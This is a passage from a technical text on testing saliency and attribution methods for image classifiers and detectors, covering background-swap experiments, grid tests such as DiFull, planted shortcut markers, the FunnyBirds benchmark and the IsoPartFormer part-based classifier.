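Unlike a copyright tag, which is an oddity of one dataset, a background appears in every photograph. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much ImageNet classifiers depend on it. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. They also made pictures with no object by covering the object's bounding box with tiles of the surrounding background.

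The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on images from the nine classes. Random guessing would be right about 11 per cent of the time.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
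| Background only | 17.8 | 43.6 |

Pasting itself causes errors. The ImageNet network's accuracy drops by 14 points even when the new background comes from the right class. Xiao and colleagues therefore measure background reliance as the difference between the second and third rows, which is 6.0 points for one version and 14.3 for the other. Across all the networks, the difference was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes. They could not fully explain why ImageNet training helped. Training on finer classes reduced the difference by only 2.3 points, and a larger dataset had almost no effect.

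They also report that about 35 per cent of images require the background, meaning that the network classifies the full photograph correctly but fails when the object is on a random background. This share is probably too high, because pasting the object causes some of the failures, and it applies to networks trained on only about 45,000 images. They also looked for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5 per cent of objects they found one that made the network output the background's class instead of the object's. A single insect background did this to as many as 52 per cent of the objects that weren't insects.

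More accurate networks were better at classifying images from the background alone, but were also less easily misled by a wrong background. Relying on the background is therefore not just a fault of weak classifiers. Xiao and colleagues point out that people also use surroundings to recognise objects, especially blurred or distorted ones.

A network trained on objects with random backgrounds varied in accuracy by at most 3.8 points across five kinds of test image that kept the right object, although it was less accurate on ordinary photographs. In two example photographs, its saliency maps highlighted more of the object than those of the ordinarily trained network. The fuller maps were right in this case because the training had changed what the network used. A method that drew equally full maps for both networks would not have shown this change.

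More recent evidence is indirect. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, built a classifier that takes images with the background removed. It scored 98.6 per cent on STL-10, a set of everyday objects and animals, compared with 99.7 for the best competing classifier that was given the background. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the scores were 97.7 and 98.7. They suggest that the background may help with classes such as ships and aircraft. The results show that a strong modern network can do nearly as well from the object alone, but not that networks given the background make no use of it.

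For networks like these, the premise behind object outlines is roughly true on average. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified 76.3 per cent of objects correctly even with a random background, and it did only slightly better than guessing when given the background alone. But the premise fails on a minority of images, and someone looking for faults most needs an accurate map of those images.

### Checking a seal detector

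Applied researchers still use overlap to argue that a model relies on the right part of the image. Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025), in *On Thin Ice*, trained a detector to find harbour seals in aerial photographs of Glacier Bay in Alaska. A detector names each object and draws a box around it. They measured how much of the area highlighted by each explanation method fell inside human-drawn boxes. The average was 67.7 per cent for LayerCAM, 58.6 per cent for HiResCAM (another relative of Grad-CAM) and 48.8 per cent for LIME.

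All three figures describe the same detector, so they can't all measure how much it relies on seals. The researchers acknowledge that scoring against boxes may penalise a map that marks only the important part of an animal.

Their better evidence comes from editing the pictures. Masking the seal removed the detection in 97.3 per cent of cases, and replacing it with noise did so in 80.0 per cent, but blurring it did so in only 21.3 per cent. They conclude that the detector relies on the seal's outline and not on contextual shortcuts. The edits support the claim about the outline but are weaker evidence against shortcuts, because the search for regions to alter stayed within or near the seal's box. A detector that needed both the seal and the surrounding ice could have given the same results. Moving the seals onto a different background, as Xiao and colleagues did with ImageNet objects, would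 test this.

The most useful maps in the study did not overlap a seal. In one photograph, the detector mistook a patch of black ice for a seal, and all three methods highlighted the ice. Based on this and similar errors, the researchers suggest adding more pictures of black ice without seals to the training data.

### Grids and disconnected cells

Some researchers avoid having to guess what a network used by building a test in which certain answers are impossible. In 2022, Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, did this with grids of photographs. They started from an existing test, the grid pointing game, which joins photographs of different classes into one picture. The saliency method draws a map for one of the classes, and its score is the share of positive saliency that falls in the matching cell. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive saliency of pixel $p$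 and $x_i$ is the matching cell, then

$$L_i=\frac{\sum_{p\in x_i}A^+(p)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{p\in x_j}A^+(p)}.$$

With four cells, a perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. The test needs no bounding boxes, and the background of each photograph counts as part of its cell. A map that marks a copyright tag can therefore score well if the tag is in the right cell. Scoring the same map against an object outline would lower its score, even if the classifier did use the tag as a shortcut.

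But the network still processes the whole grid, and one cell may contain evidence for another's class. In one of Rao and colleagues' examples, two cells show different breeds of dog. The second dog affects the score for the first dog's breed, so a map that marks both dogs could be correct and still lose points.

Their stricter test, DiFull, removes this possibility. The network processes each photograph separately, and each cell has its own classification head, the final part of the network, which turns features into class scores. No pixel in one cell can affect the score computed from another, so any saliency outside the cell being explained is an error. They also put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right cells. This shows whether a method highlights everything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it.

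Grad-CAM makes this mistake because it applies one averaged weight per feature map to every cell, even though the derivative of the top left cell's score is zero everywhere outside that cell. If the invented bird appeared in both corners and the other two cells contained neither of the toy network's patterns, Grad-CAM would highlight both birds equally and score 0.5. Layer-CAM weights each position by its own derivative, so its map is zero in the disconnected cells.

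Rao and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, using 2,000 maps per method for each test. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the test. On the ordinary grid, Grad-CAM located the right cell well, while integrated gradients and other methods based on input-pixel gradients put positive saliency outside the right cell almost as often as inside it. When the cells were disconnected, the gradient methods were nearly perfect and Grad-CAM did worse.

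A near-perfect score on DiFull is easy for a gradient method to get, because the gradient of a disconnected pixel is zero by definition. The same methods did poorly when all the cells were connected. A good DiFull score can therefore rule out attribution to disconnected pixels, but it doesn't show that a map is informative.

The ranking also changed when the methods explained the same part of the network. Grad-CAM normally explains only the steps after the last convolutional layer, whereas integrated gradients explains the whole network, starting from the pixels. When Rao and colleagues applied both at the last convolutional layer, the two methods located cells about equally well on the ordinary grid, so much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage had come from explaining only those later steps, which is easier.

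They then blurred the pixel-level maps from integrated gradients. On VGG11, heavily blurred maps beat Grad-CAM on the ordinary grid. The blur had a standard deviation of about 64 pixels, on photographs 224 pixels wide. Blurring that much helps to identify the correct quarter of a picture, but it would make a map of a bird's beak hard to tell from a map of its whole head and chest.

Grid tests cannot determine how much of an object a map should cover. A map that highlights only a bird's head, the whole bird or only the sky behind it scores 1 as long as it stays inside the bird's cell. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which exists because nobody knows which pixels *within* the cell deserve the credit.

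### Planted markers

A researcher can also create a shortcut on purpose and check whether a saliency map highlights it. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2021), Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues did this with D-RISE, a version of RISE for object detectors. D-RISE weights each random mask by the similarity between the detection being explained and its closest match in the masked image. To calculate this similarity, it multiplies the overlap between the two boxes, the similarity of their class probabilities and, if the detector provides it, a score for whether the new box contains any object.

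One test of D-RISE used a detector trained on a large set of photographs in which every fire hydrant and stop sign had a coloured dot on a top corner of its bounding box. When the dot was moved away from a hydrant in a test photograph, the detector detected a hydrant where there was only background, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. A map averaged over many hydrant detections also had a bright spot in the top left corner, where the dots had been.

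Even with a planted cue, only part of the correct answer is known. On test photographs without dots, average precision fell by about 11 per cent for hydrants and 13 per cent for stop signs. The detector could therefore still find most of these objects without the dot, so a correct map should often mark both the dot and part of the object, in unknown proportions. In another photograph the detector called a hydrant a bottle. The paper attributes this error to the dot in one place and to the hydrant's bottle-like top in another. The experiment also gives only examples and no score, so it shows that D-RISE can reveal a planted cue but not how often it does.

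Markers like the dot can test whether a map leaves out something important. They are less useful for deciding how much of the hydrant the map should include, because the researchers controlled the dot but not how the network used the hydrant.

### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) comes closer to testing coverage directly. It uses 50,500 generated pictures of cartoon birds from 50 invented species. All the birds have the same neutral body, and each species has a different combination of parts, chosen from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. Because the pictures come from a three-dimensional model, the software can draw the same bird without its beak, leaving no hole or grey patch.

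A network trained only on complete birds might still respond unreliably to a beakless one. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed between zero and five parts at random from the birds in half of the training pictures, and trained the network to accept every species that matched the remaining parts. This avoids the main weakness of deletion and insertion tests, which show a network pictures unlike its training data.

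Several of their measures relate to coverage. They first turn a map into a list of marked parts, which are those that receive more than a chosen share of the total saliency. The preservation check removes every part not on the list and records how often the network keeps its answer. The deletion check removes the marked parts and records how often the answer changes. Distractibility identifies the bird parts and background objects whose individual removal lowers the class score by less than 5 per cent, and records how many of them the map correctly leaves out. The preservation and deletion checks penalise a map that misses evidence, while distractibility penalises one that marks too much.

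They also compare each part's saliency with the drop in score when the software removes that part. The last column below gives the rank correlation between the two, converted from their scale of 0 to 1. Higher is better in every column. BagNet and ProtoPNet are classifiers that supply their own explanations. BagNet scores small patches separately, and ProtoPNet compares patches with learned examples.

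| Network and explanation | Preservation | Deletion | Unimportant parts left out | Correlation with part removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| VGG16, integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-50, integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| BagNet | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
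| ProtoPNet | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.58 | −0.52 |

Most of these explanations find the parts that matter fairly well but rank their importance poorly. Hesse and colleagues call the poor ranking a weakness of every method they examined. A user could put some trust in which parts a good map marks, but not in their relative brightness.

All 50 species in this dataset have the same body, and the researchers confirmed that nobody could do better than guess the species from a picture with all five parts removed. A correct map of why the network chose one species should leave the body out, so a map of the whole bird is wrong. But the measures barely test whether a map leaves the body out, because the software never removes the body and so never lists it as unimportant.

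The penalty for marking too many parts is also mild. Suppose a picture has ten background objects that don't matter and two bird parts that could be removed without affecting the network's output. A map that marks all five bird parts and no background leaves out 10 of the 12 unimportant items and scores 0.83. It would get the full score for preservation and almost the full score for deletion.

Redundant evidence is a problem here too. The parts allow 2,592 combinations and the dataset uses only 50, so any four of the five parts are usually enough to identify a species. If the tail is missing, the chance that another species shares the remaining four parts is about 14 per cent, and it is lower if any other part is missing. A network that used this redundancy fully could lose any single part with little effect. Every part would then count as unimportant, and a map that marked any of them would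 lose points. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that measuring importance this way assumes a simplified model that processes each part individually.

Finally, they choose the threshold for marking a part to best balance missing parts and extra parts. The scores therefore show how well a map can do with a good threshold, but someone looking at a coloured overlay of an ordinary photograph has no such threshold.

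### Parts encoded in isolation

The cartoon birds let researchers control the pictures. Tomczyk and colleagues instead changed the classifier so that its explanation is part of its computation. They did this because Aniraj and colleagues had found leakage in vision transformers, meaning that the features stored at a bird's head also contain information about its wings.

Tomczyk and colleagues first measured how much existing classifiers depend on that leakage. These classifiers explain an answer by crediting evidence to image regions, such as a wing or a patch that resembles a learned example. They passed each credited region through the network without the rest of the image, then retrained the last layers under the same restriction. The first three columns below give accuracy on CUB in per cent. The first figure in the last row is for a version of their own classifier, IsoPartFormer, in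 which the parts can exchange information freely.

| Classifier | Regions share information | Regions alone | Regions alone, retrained | Claimed and measured effects, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 0.17 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 | 0.11 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 | 0.34 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 | 0.04 |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.6 | – | 91.9 | 0.94 |

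IsoPartFormer divides the object into six parts, found without human annotation, and processes each one separately. It also processes every pair of parts together, because some evidence lies in how two parts relate. The score for class $c$ is a sum of one term for each part $k$ and one for each pair $(u,v)$:

$$z_c=\sum_k z_c^{(k)}+\sum_{(u,v)} z_c^{(uv)}.$$

To explain an answer, they take each term for the chosen class and subtract the same term's average over the next three most likely classes. The differences add up exactly to the chosen class's lead over the average score of those three.

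The last column of the table shows the results of a test of these claims. For 200 bird photographs, Tomczyk and colleagues compared the contribution claimed for each part with the effect of removing that part from the picture. The rank correlation was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer and at most 0.34 for six competitors. Another table in the paper gives 0.90 for the finished model, still far above the competitors' scores.

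This design should produce a high correlation. If the score is a sum and each part's term depends only on that part, removing one part leaves the other terms unchanged. The result confirms that the construction works, but it is not evidence that part-based explanations of other networks are accurate. Comparing it with the version of the same classifier whose parts share information is more informative. That version's correlation was only 0.31, which suggests that leakage between parts lowered the correlation and that the choice of parts is an unlikely cause.

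However, isolating groups of features is not enough on its own. SOP already processes its groups separately, and less than 3 per cent of the evidence for a group changed when the researchers removed the others, but SOP's correlation was still only 0.04.

The pair terms could also describe redundancy, which a single number per part cannot. For the invented classifier that recognises a bird from its head or its tail, the terms would be 1 for the head, 1 for the tail and −1 for the pair, so the total is 1 if either or both are visible. Shapley values would be the same for this classifier and one that needs both parts.

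The isolated-parts model is less informative about coverage than its correlation suggests. It removes the background first and assigns every remaining patch to one of the six parts, so its explanation always spans the whole object. The numbers rank the parts, but the explanation doesn't show which pixels within a part mattered. If one part includes both the bill and the forehead, the explanation can't show which of them mattered. The model also weights each part's term by the share of the object it covers, which favors large parts.

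In a pilot study with 33 people, participants predicted IsoPartFormer's answers 51.5 per cent of the time from its explanations, compared with 38.4 per cent for Grad-CAM and 33.3 per cent for PDiscoFormer. Tomczyk and colleagues report statistical significance only for the difference between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer.

### From built models to ordinary ones

Each of these tests uses unusual data or an unusual network to make the correct answer known, so its results may not hold for a standard classifier applied to ordinary photographs.

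Whether Grad-CAM's failure on disconnected cells carries over to another network depends on that network's design, which anyone can check. In an ordinary CAM-type network, the derivative is the same at every position, so averaging loses nothing and this error can't arise. In networks with more complicated final layers, the derivatives vary, so averaging them could mislead.

The FunnyBirds rankings are harder to transfer because they changed between networks even on the same pictures. Averaged over the benchmark's measures of explanation quality, Grad-CAM scored 0.86 with VGG16, 0.69 with ResNet-50 and 0.66 with a vision transformer. Integrated gradients was steadier, at 0.85, 0.81 and 0.82. The benchmark's networks were also trained on birds with missing parts, such as beaks. Ordinary networks, which lack this training, may react differently when a real bird's beak is hidden.

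Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic versions with textured parts and photographic backgrounds, and the measurements changed little. They still recommend also testing methods on natural images, but they defend the cartoon birds because existing methods have trouble explaining networks truthfully even under these easy conditions. Poor performance on the birds is therefore a good reason to distrust a method, unless something specific to the test explains the failure, as it does for Grad-CAM on the disconnected grid. Good performance on such an easy test is weaker evidence in a method's favor.

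IsoPartFormer, like CALM, explains only its own predictions. A hospital or a wildlife agency could adopt it, but it is about 0.7 points less accurate on CUB than the version whose parts share information.

Editing real photographs, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the Ferrari, comes closest to providing a known answer for an existing classifier. Adding a suspected cue to a picture of another class tests whether the cue can produce the label, and removing it from a picture of its own class tests whether the label depends on it. These edits don't require an outline of the object, but someone has to suspect the cue first. A saliency map can suggest such a cue only if the method is allowed to mark areas outside the object.
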